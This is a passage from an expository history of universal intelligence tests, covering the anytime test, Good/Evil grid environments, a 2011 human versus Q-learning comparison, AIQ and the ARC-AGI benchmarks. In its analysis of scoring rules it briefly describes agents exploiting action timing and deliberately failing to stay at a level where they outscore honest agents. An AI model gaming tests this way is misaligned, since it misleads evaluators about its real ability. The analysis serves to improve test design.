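and n is the number of actions. If an agent makes 20 actions in the first 30 seconds of a 60-second slot and then stops, only its first 10 rewards count. If it makes them all in the first 3 seconds, only one counts. As the idle time increases, n* falls to 0, and so does the score. Hernández-Orallo proved that in a balanced environment, no rule for when to stop can give a random agent a positive score in the long run, provided the agent does not know when the slot will end.

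Hernández-Orallo checked eight combinations of scoring rule and environment type against 12 desirable features. The new rule in balanced environments had 11 of them, more than any other combination. The missing feature is resistance to other ways of exploiting the timing. An agent can still gain by delaying an action when its current average is higher than the one it expects afterwards. No timing strategy is best in every balanced environment, so Hernández-Orallo accepts good timing as part of what the test measures.

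The rule can also hurt an honest agent. If the problem gets so much harder that the elapsed time doubles between one action and the next, the examiner is ignoring half of the agent's rewards just before the second action.

### Adaptive tests for people

Psychologists already use computerised adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far, usually starting with one of medium difficulty. Someone who answers correctly gets a harder question next, so the test includes few questions that are far too easy or far too hard for them.

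Conventional adaptive tests estimate the difficulty of each question from earlier test-takers' answers, often through item response theory. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe have no such population, so they calculate difficulty instead. They also start with the easiest questions, because a middle difficulty is not a meaningful starting point for an agent that might be anything from a simple program to a superhuman one.

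The test's designers considered starting with the Planck time, about 10^(−43) seconds, as the shortest time slot that could matter. A person would then have scored zero in about 244 rounds before a slot lasted a second.

The two kinds of test also score ability differently, and the older method has an advantage. Under item response theory, as in C-test ONE, ability is the difficulty at which the test-taker succeeds half the time. The anytime test uses difficulty to choose the next environment but gives every reward the same weight, so a reward of 0.5 adds as much to the total at level 4 as at level 40.

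Hernández-Orallo and Dowe hoped to borrow more from item response theory, which uses curves that relate ability to the chance of success. They left open whether anyone could calculate these curves from an environment's program. If so, the examiner could estimate ability as with people, but without needing earlier test-takers.

### The grid of Good and Evil

One class of environment that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe is a 9-by-9 grid of cells. The agent can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. Opposite edges connect, so an agent that leaves on the left comes back on the right.

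Two objects, Good and Evil, also move around the grid. Each repeats a fixed path, such as up, up, left, right, down, down. They cannot share a cell after the start. If both are about to enter the same cell, one of them, picked at random, moves and the other stays. The agent can share a cell with either.

In each round the agent observes its four neighbouring cells and learns whether each contains Good or Evil and whether it is at the edge of the grid. Its reward is

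r = 1 / (distance to Good + 1) − 1 / (distance to Evil + 1)

where the distances are straight lines that can cross the edges. If the agent is in the same cell as Good, and Evil is three columns and four rows away, the distance to Evil is 5 and the reward is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. If Good and Evil trade places, the reward is −0.83. An agent at the same distance from both gets 0.

The grid meets both conditions for a good test item. It is reward-sensitive because Good and Evil are always in different cells, so where the agent goes affects its reward. It is balanced because an agent that moves at random spends equal time in every cell in the long run. Its average distance from Good therefore equals its average distance from Evil, and the two halves of the formula cancel out.

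The paths of Good and Evil change from one environment to the next, and their complexity determines the difficulty. In one of the simplest environments, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. The agent cannot see what is in its own cell, but a reward above 0.5 is possible only in Good's cell, so the agent can tell when it has found Good. A simple strategy is to move at random until it receives such a reward and then keep moving left. If Good and Evil are in different rows, the agent's reward will average between about 0.69 and 0.82 from then on, depending on how many rows apart they are.

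If Good and Evil are in the same row, they sometimes try to enter the same cell. Half the time, Evil gets in and Good stays behind. The agent, still moving left, lands on Evil one step away from Good and gets a reward of 1/2 − 1 = −0.5. It then has to start wandering again. A smarter agent would learn to predict the collision.

The grid is easy to understand but narrow for a test called universal, since every task is to follow one moving object and avoid another. Hernandez-Orallo (2010), in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*, set out a more general class of environments, and Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, describe how it works. A randomly generated network of cells replaces the grid, and other agents can move through it, following rules written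 in a language that can express any computation. Good and Evil follow the same pattern of behaviour and leave rewards of opposite sign in the cells they visit, which keeps the environment balanced.

Even this class is unlikely to produce an environment with other intelligent agents by chance, because such an environment needs a very long program and so has a probability close to zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe regard this as a serious omission, since people and animals evolved among competitors and companions. They cite a study in which young children and chimpanzees had similar skills with physical objects, but the children were better at dealing with others. They suggest testing agents alone first and then putting agents of similar ability together.

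### What nobody has proved

The score is an average, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe assume that it converges as the test goes on. They had no proof in 2010, and they wrote in their slides that this "should be shown theoretically or experimentally".

The assumption matters because the test keeps raising the level as long as the agent earns positive rewards. If every agent eventually reaches a level at which it does no better than chance, its rewards then hover around 0, and its average approaches 0 as the test continues. An agent that alternated between rewards of 0.5 and −0.4 would stay around the same level, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and would average 0.05 whether that level was 6 or 60.

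Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. An agent that earns 0.5 in every round doubles its level in about three rounds, so an agent that can reach level 40 gets only about three more good rounds than one that gets stuck at level 20. Their scores would differ little. The agent that fails on purpose, which averages 0.17, could even outscore an honest agent struggling at the limit of its ability.

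Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that complex environments still reward simple skills. For example, one environment might behave like a second if the agent's first action is "left" and like a third if it is anything else. Its program is about as long as the other two combined, but the agent faces only one of those simpler environments. If most complex environments contain simple parts like this, an agent with some ability always does a little better than chance, and a more able agent does better still. The level then rises forever and the average settles above 0. They think this holds for Kolmogorov complexity but say it remains to be confirmed for Kt_max, the measure the test uses.

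A simpler solution would be to report the level. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the level is useful extra information but should not be used as an alternative measure of intelligence. Three years later, though, they described the test's result as a combination of how far the agent can get in complexity and speed. That would be a better score than the average reward, but the algorithm does not calculate it.

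Hibbard objects in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* that a measure with finitely many environments cannot distinguish between agents above some level of ability. This is true of any fixed sample, but the adaptive version can always move on to more complex environments, so the objection applies to it only because testing time is limited.

Hibbard's alternative does use the level as the score. The agent plays a guessing game against an opponent that outputs a 0 or a 1 each round and tries not to match the agent's prediction. The agent beats an opponent if, from some round on, it predicts every output correctly. Its intelligence is the largest m for which it beats every opponent with at most m internal states, and the time it needs separates agents with the same m. There are always harder opponents. But a two-state opponent can be wired in 256 ways and a four-state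 one in nearly 17 million. Although many of these wirings are equivalent, establishing even a low score would take a great deal of testing.

Hernández-Orallo also later moved away from the adaptive design. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) proposes weighting tasks by the complexity of a policy that performs acceptably, much like the planned extension of C-test ONE to small games. This fits games better than Kt_max does. By Kt_max, Go may well count as simpler than chess because its rules are shorter, although Go is very hard to play well.

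It is also unclear whether the test is practical for people, since Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave open how long a person or an ape would need for a good assessment. The algorithm runs each environment for about half as long as all the earlier ones combined, so in a one-hour test the last environment takes 20 minutes and the one before it about 13. Only eight environments last longer than a minute. If a person's rewards typically varied by 0.5 from one environment to another, the average over those eight would have a standard error of about 0.18, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding one more environment would take another half hour.

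## Interactive tests tried on programs and people

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports the first experiment to give people and a program the same universal test. Twenty people and a standard learning program took a simplified anytime test, which did not adapt to the examinee or account for speed. The program scored slightly higher, which the researchers took as a sign that something was wrong with the test.

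### Seven exercises with Good and Evil

The test has seven exercises, each on a network of cells. The first network has three cells and the last has nine. Numbered actions lead from one cell to another, and action 0 means staying put. A computer randomly picks the connections and a list of actions for Good and Evil, such as 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0. Good and Evil both repeat this list until the exercise ends, but they start in different cells. On average, the list has as many actions as the network has cells.

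*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on the same experiment, describes the rewards. The examinee, Good and Evil all move at once. The examinee gets a positive reward for landing in the same cell as Good, a negative one for landing with Evil, and no reward in any other cell. To do well, it has to predict Good's next move. It can see the whole network, but it doesn't know in advance which of the other two is Good.

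The exercises last from 20 rounds in the smallest network to 80 in the largest, for a total of 350 rounds. At about four seconds a move, a person needs roughly 23 minutes to finish the test.

The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from one university department, aged 20 to 50. They saw the cells as coloured squares, with thick borders around the ones they could reach. Plain symbols stood for Good, Evil and themselves, because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil. After each move, an arrow pointing up or down showed whether the reward was positive or negative.

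The program was Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1989. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, where a state here is one arrangement of Good, Evil and the program itself. After each move it adjusts one entry:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α was 0.05 and the discount factor γ was 0.35. Every entry started at 2, and the researchers rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 2. Suppose the program tries an action in a new state, lands on Good for a reward of 2, and finds itself in another new state. The entry becomes 2 + 0.05 × (2 + 0.35 × 2 − 2) = 2.035, so the program will prefer that action the next time it is in exactly the same state. If it had landed on Evil, the entry would have dropped to 1.935. The program learns nothing about states it has not visited, even similar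 ones.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

An agent that moves at random averages 0, and the maximum score is 1. Q-learning's lead of 0.022 over people could easily be due to chance. The published statistics imply a 95% interval from about 0.09 in Q-learning's favour to about 0.05 in people's. The sample was small, but this interval makes a large human lead unlikely, at least among people like those tested.

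The researchers estimated an exercise's complexity by compressing its list of actions with ordinary file compression and measuring the length of the result. One list of 26 digits shrank to a length of 19. Insa Cabrera calls this measure clearly crude. Both people and Q-learning earned lower rewards as complexity rose, but complexity accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% in Q-learning's.

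### Why a near tie counted against the test

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer.

If researchers accept a test only when it confirms the ranking they already believe in, they can never use it to correct that ranking. In this case, though, they had other grounds for the ranking. The program could only fill in its table, while the people could also read, cook and write papers. A measure of general ability should reflect some of that difference.

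The test did give sensible results for programs on their own. Insa Cabrera's thesis compares Q-learning with three agents that follow fixed rules: one that moves at random, a "follower" that steps onto Good whenever Good is within reach, and an "oracle" that knows where Good is about to go. After 10,000 rounds in a network of eight cells, the oracle averaged about 0.83, Q-learning 0.625, the follower 0.5 and the random agent 0.

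Sequence tests had shown a similar pattern. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) reports that people's scores on the original C-test correlated highly with their IQ test scores. But Sanghi and Dowe's program showed that a machine could do well on such puzzles and little else. A test can evidently rank people or programs sensibly within their own group and still fail to put both on one scale.

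The researchers offered several explanations for the near tie, and they are not equally good.

The researchers chose Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 rounds. That is 4 billion rounds of preparation, while the people had none. The preparation fixed only those two settings, however, and gave the program no information about where Good would go in any particular exercise.

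In a questionnaire afterwards, most of the people said they had understood the game only about halfway through and had mostly moved at random until then. By that point the patterns were getting harder, so the effects of learning and difficulty may have cancelled out. That would explain why people's average reward hardly changed from the smallest network to the largest. This explanation is the best supported, since it comes from the participants themselves. The two effects can't be separated because everyone did the exercises in the same order, but a few practice exercises would have tested the explanation.

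Another explanation, which is only partly right, is that the exercises did not allow knowledge to build up. People are supposed to be much better than Q-learning at reusing what they know, but a pattern learned in one network is useless in the next. The rules of the game did carry over, however, and people benefited from them once they had worked them out, whereas Q-learning started each exercise from scratch.

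A test that changed a familiar task might have shown a clearer difference between programs and people. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, simplified Atari games and found that trained programs did much worse on the simpler versions, while people did not.

The researchers also blamed the universal distribution, under which rich or social behaviour is extremely unlikely. This is a fair criticism of the distribution, but it doesn't explain much about the 2011 result, because the experiment hardly used the distribution. Every examinee got one network of each size, and the patterns were plain lists of random actions. Shane Legg and Joel Veness, who published a rival test the same year, suspected that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

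A longer test might not have helped people either, because they already found some of the hardest patterns very difficult, while Q-learning improves with more rounds.

### Adding other agents

The researchers followed up one explanation, the lack of social tasks. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) put several programs into the same network.

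The difficulty of an environment that contains other agents depends on how capable those agents are, so the examiner has to measure them first. The Darwin-Wallace distribution is a theoretical way around this. It starts with a population of very simple agents in random environments, replaces those that earn little reward, and repeats, so that each generation faces more capable agents than the last. Running this process looked intractable, so the 2012 experiment used ready-made programs instead: the random agent, the follower, the oracle, Q-learning, and two related algorithms, SARSA and QV-learning. Agents that landed in the same cell split the reward.

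| Agents in a nine-cell network | Rounds | Average reward of the three learning programs |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10,000 | approaching the follower's, which was just above 0.5 |
| All six, competing | 10,000 | about the same as the random agent's |
| Three learning programs and the random agent | 10,000 | below 0.02 |
| Three learning programs only | 100,000 | near 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

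The size of the tables caused this collapse. A program alone in a nine-cell network has to deal with at most 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 arrangements of itself, Good and Evil. Each additional agent multiplies that number by nine, so three agents make 52,488 arrangements and six make more than 38 million. Even in 100,000 rounds, three learning programs would meet each arrangement only about twice on average. Clever opponents were not the cause, since the collapse also happened when the only newcomer that couldn't learn was moving at random.

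The researchers then made the agents cooperate by giving each one the group's average reward, so an agent could no longer tell whether its own move or another agent's had produced the reward. With all six agents, the learning programs did no better than before. With only the three learning programs, they did slightly better overall than when competing, and SARSA improved most. In a contest between two Q-learning agents and two SARSA agents, the teams scored about the same, but within each team one agent averaged around 0.13 and the other close to 0.

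Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would cope where the programs had failed, and suggested repeating the experiment with people. They may well be right, but a human win would be weak evidence of social intelligence. If one aimless bystander can ruin a program's score, the test mainly measures the ability to ignore irrelevant information. A program that treats similar arrangements alike, as a neural network can, might pass it without any social ability.

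The extra agents also make the test unbalanced. A random agent no longer averages 0, because the other agents take most of the positive rewards and leave it with more of the negative ones.

### AIQ: environments from random programs

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the universal intelligence measure. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) estimates it by drawing programs at random and using each as an environment.

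They wrote the environments in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols. The symbols move a pointer along a tape, add or subtract 1, read, write, and open or close a loop. BF suits the purpose because a computer can string symbols together at random until it draws the one that ends the program. Legg and Veness added a symbol that produces a random value, so that environments could involve chance. The test works like this:

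1. Draw a program. Remove pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus, and discard programs that lack instructions for reading or writing.
2. In each round, put the agent's recent actions on the input tape and run the program.
3. Scale the first symbol it writes to a reward between −100 and +100, and give the agent the next symbol as an observation.
4. Discard the program if it takes more than 1,000 steps in any round. About 90% stay within the limit.
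5. Repeat with many programs and average the agent's results.

The estimate is

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V(π, p), summed over the N programs p in the sample

where V is the reward that agent π collects in one trial. The factor 2^(−K) has disappeared because random drawing already turns up short programs more often.

This saves a lot of computing. The examiner never has to find the shortest program for an environment, whereas Legg and Veness report that the C-test had to run more than 2 trillion programs to establish the complexity of one with 15 symbols. The drawback is that nobody knows the true complexity of a given AIQ environment, only the length of one program that produces it.

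The sample also contains fewer trivial environments than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimates would suggest. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up just under 40% of it. Longer programs made up the rest because there are so many of them, even though each one is very unlikely. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting and could not understand many of those with 30.

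### Getting a precise score from fewer programs

Random sampling is slow because halving the error takes four times as many programs. Running the test on several processor cores made it about ten times faster. Legg and Veness used three statistical methods to reduce the number of programs needed.

Stratified sampling divides the programs into groups and draws more from those where an agent's results vary most. Suppose the agent's results have a standard deviation of 10 on short programs, which make up 40% of the distribution, and 50 on long programs, which make up the other 60%. The best split is proportional to 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.6 × 50 = 30, so about 12% of the sample should be short programs and 88% long ones. The final average still weights the groups at 40% and 60%, so oversampling long programs does not bias it. In AIQ, stratified sampling worked about as well as taking four times as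 many samples.

When comparing two agents, Legg and Veness gave both the same programs, so that neither could win by drawing an easier set. The variance of the difference between the scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

If each score has a variance of 100 and their covariance is 80, the difference has a variance of 40. With separate samples, the variance would be 200.

The third method ran every program twice, the second time with the sign of each reward reversed. This gives the random agent an expected score of zero, much as Alexander and Hutter's mirror-image environments later did. The method usually improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5 for the other agents.

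### What the ranking confirmed

Legg and Veness tested six agents. In order of sophistication, they were:

- Random, which acts at random.
- Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning.
- Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier moves.
- HLQ(λ), a version that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI.

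After 100,000 rounds per program, the agents finished in exactly this order, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top. Legg and Hutter had ranked their example agents by argument alone, so it was an advance to run a version of their measure and get the results they had predicted. The check is limited because the designers chose both the agents and the expected order. They also acknowledge that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct.

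The ranking also depended on the length of the trial. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its detailed model of the environment takes a long time to learn, and the first attempts to fix this failed. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan raised its score steadily. A longer memory seemed to help only up to a depth of 8.

Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, lengthened the observations, and swapped the order of reward and observation. The results stayed broadly the same. This is mild evidence that they don't depend heavily on the choice of reference machine, but every variant still used BF. Legg and Veness call their evidence on natural reference machines a single data point.

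### Later runs and language models

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the AIQ experiments. The results for the four simpler learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, though sensitive to its settings and perhaps not complex enough. The test is also laborious, because the examiner has to find each agent's best settings before the score means much. Vadinský proposed changes and implemented some of them, and a second paper the same year analysed what the programs do, with the aim of improving the environments.

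Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two newer algorithms that learn with neural networks, VPG and PPO. With little training, the scores differed widely, and PPO learned faster than VPG. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum as classical Q-learning. PPO dates from 2017, 28 years after Q-learning, and researchers have used such methods in environments far too complex for a simple table. Since PPO's maximum score was no better than Q-learning's, the test is probably too easy to distinguish strong agents, which fits Vadinský's worry about complexity.

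*Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended the series to deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. The "AIQ Benchmark" in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) is unrelated despite its similar name, and consists of subtests modelled on a standard IQ test for adults.

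All of these AIQ runs, including the one from 2025, tested reinforcement learning programs and not language models. One obvious obstacle to testing language models is cost. The original setting of 10,000 programs with 100,000 rounds each requires a billion moves. If each reply from a language model cost a tenth of a cent, a single score would cost a million dollars. A hundred programs with 1,000 rounds each would cost only 100 dollars, but the sampling error would be about ten times as large, and slow learners would have no time to catch up.

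Language models do take other kinds of interactive tests. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* describes ARC-AGI-3, which has AI agents play video games. The 2011 near tie is therefore relevant to the history of test design but doesn't show how people compare with current AI.

### An identical test on unequal terms

In 2011, people and Q-learning faced the same networks, patterns and rewards, but they did not face them on equal terms.

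The program and the people received the task in different forms. Q-learning received each position as a string such as 101|000|010, in which each group of digits is a cell and the digits show whether Good, Evil and the program are there. In this example, Good and the program share the first cell, and Evil is in the third. Insa Cabrera wrote this format for the program because the environment's own description was unsuitable for its table. The format left out everything that didn't matter, while the people had to discover for themselves what mattered, and several said that the colours of the cells had distracted them.

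The researchers tried to make the test neutral by using a network instead of a flat grid. People and many animals are born with a sense of space, and a programmer could build in routines for measuring distance, so a grid could give people, animals and programs an advantage that has nothing to do with learning. But finding one's way through space is also part of what makes people capable in the real world, so leaving it out isn't obviously fairer than keeping it in.

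Speed raises a similar problem. People and Q-learning both got 350 rounds, which favours whoever learns most from each move. Giving both the same 23 minutes would instead have favoured whoever moves fastest. Q-learning could have played many thousands of rounds in that time, and in the eight-cell example it eventually averaged more than 0.6. A person who takes four seconds per move would need 11 hours to play 10,000 rounds, and more than four and a half days without sleep to play the 100,000 rounds of a single AIQ program.

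The people also read instructions explaining which symbol was theirs, that they should collect positive rewards, and that speed did not count. Q-learning needs no such explanation because it is built to seek reward. A chimpanzee would have to work out from the fruit alone that the exercise was worth doing. Prior knowledge also differs, because an examiner can clear Q-learning's table between exercises but can't make an adult forget the games they have played.

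To deal with such differences, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would keep the task the same and change the interface for each examinee. The examiner first specifies the task and its scoring in abstract, computational terms, then looks for a way to present it to each examinee. Researchers who study animals already do something like this when they take a type of grammar from computer science and look for a way to test whether a species can recognise it.

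Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule that an interface must not add or hide information is hard to apply. One formal version requires a one-to-one translation between interfaces, so that no information is lost. An encrypted display would meet that requirement, although no person could use it. They accept that the effort of translation also needs some limit. Many interfaces would still qualify as fair under such a limit, and they expect people to score much better with a graphical display than with a raw string of characters containing the same information.

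A common approach is to look for the best fair interface for each examinee, but the score then depends on how good the examiner is at finding one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. A high score through a fair interface is good evidence of ability, but a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right interface yet. The same caution applies to language models, whose results can depend on the software around them.

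Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say the 2011 result shows that the prototype does not measure intelligence properly, but does not count against its universality. The distinction is useful because a test can be open to every kind of agent and still measure the wrong thing. But the experiment cannot show how much of the near tie between people and Q-learning came from the task and how much from the interfaces. An examiner could test this by giving similar groups of people the same exercises with different displays. If changing the colours and symbols moved their average by more than 0.022, the interface would have a larger effect than the measured gap between people and Q-learning.

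## Tests of learning new tasks as efficiently as people

In the 2011 experiment, researchers tuned Q-learning at length before comparing it with people who had never seen the game. None of the tests described so far lowers a system's score for such preparation. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of intelligence must do so. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

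His reason is that developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in their own knowledge of the task or training the program on enormous amounts of data, and neither necessarily makes it better at other tasks. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

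### Chollet's formula

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every course of practice, C, that brings the agent up to the required skill.

- ω (omega) is the value that the examiner places on the task.
- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- p(C) is the probability that the agent gets that course of practice.
- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the agent has before it starts.
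- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the agent receives during practice, as a fraction of the solution's length.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is missing both from the agent at the start and from the simplest program that does perfectly in practice.

The "solution" is the shortest program that performs the task well enough, so these shares are ratios of Kolmogorov complexities. Suppose the solution is 100 bits long. An agent starts with 20 of those bits, gets another 40 from practice, and has to come up with the last 40 itself. If ω, θ and p(C) are all 1, three agents would score as follows.

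| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Ready-made program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Experience (E) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 |

The slow learner has to see everything twice, so its experience counts double. The ready-made program scores 0 however well it performs, because its developer built in the 40 bits that the other two had to work out.

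Generalisation difficulty depends on the idea that the simplest rule for past cases can be wrong about new ones. In Chollet's example, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the simplest rules that fit is "positive numbers are true". That rule fails if the next number is −0.1 and is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both earlier numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right. The example doesn't show that the simplest rule usually fails. AIXI would also be less affected by this problem, because it averages over all the programs that fit.

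The formula inherits two problems from Kolmogorov complexity: nobody can calculate it exactly, and its values depend on the reference machine.

### Why people are the standard

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. He thinks no agent, including a person, is general in that sense, and he calls universal intelligence a "conceptually unsound" goal for AI research.

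In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even a very fit person could not cope on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

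This does not refute Legg and Hutter, who never claimed that people would score highly. Chollet's practical argument is stronger. An examiner has to weight tasks somehow, and weights based on what people do give results that people can interpret. But the value ω is then a matter of opinion, as Chollet concedes, so Legg and Hutter's objection to the Turing Ratio also applies here.

For a fair comparison, Chollet requires that examinees can learn the same tasks, are compared at a fixed level of skill, and have similar prior knowledge. Nobody can list everything an adult knows, so he restricts the tasks to ones that rely only on "core knowledge", the small set of assumptions that people are born with, according to one theory in developmental psychology. These assumptions concern objects that persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

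### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker has three attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet avoided generating most of the tasks with a program because a developer could reverse-engineer it. He saw the same vulnerability as a weakness of the C-test. Of the 1,000 tasks, 200 were secret.

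The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. According to Chollet's figures, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, and that December OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

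ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more steps per task. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a task, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at a cost of 20 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Commercial models had also passed 85%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

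Some of this progress may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop to run the tests, says in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a task. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colour code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, though not necessarily the secret tasks. The foundation suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

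Such training would increase P and lower the score in Chollet's formula, but it raises the ARC-AGI percentages, which count only solved tasks. In the 2026 competition, a small model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It probably started with far less knowledge than the large language models that beat it, but this didn't affect the ranking.

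### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. Each game's first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes do not help.

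The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration. It keeps the other 110, which are harder, in two private sets, one for testing commercial models and one for its competition.

To find out which games people could solve, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where 486 people tried 414 candidate games. They earned at least 115 dollars for a 90-minute session, plus 5 dollars for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game is solvable by somebody, not that a typical person can solve them all.

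The score rewards agents for using few actions. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for visual reasoning, gives the official scoring rule for a level:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The examiner stops a commercial model at five times the baseline, where it could get at most 4%.

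Later levels count for more. The table shows an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | not finished | 0 |

The agent's score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1) / 15, or about 37%. Because it finished only four levels, it could not have scored more than 10/15, however efficiently it played. The overall result is the average of the scores for all the games.

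Actions stand in for Chollet's E, the amount of experience. They are a reasonable substitute because each action shows the agent something new about the game, and an agent that tries everything soon takes many actions. However, the rule does not count reasoning, tool use or time. ARC Prize reports the cost of each run separately.

A score of 100% is also well above what most people would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. One reason is that the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, while an unfinished level counts as zero in a player's score. Squaring the ratio lowers scores further, so someone who finished every level but used 40% more actions than the baseline would score 51%.

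### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model the foundation tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up a shorthand for planning moves.

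The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The adapter uses the company's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations instead of dropping the oldest parts.

| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
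| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
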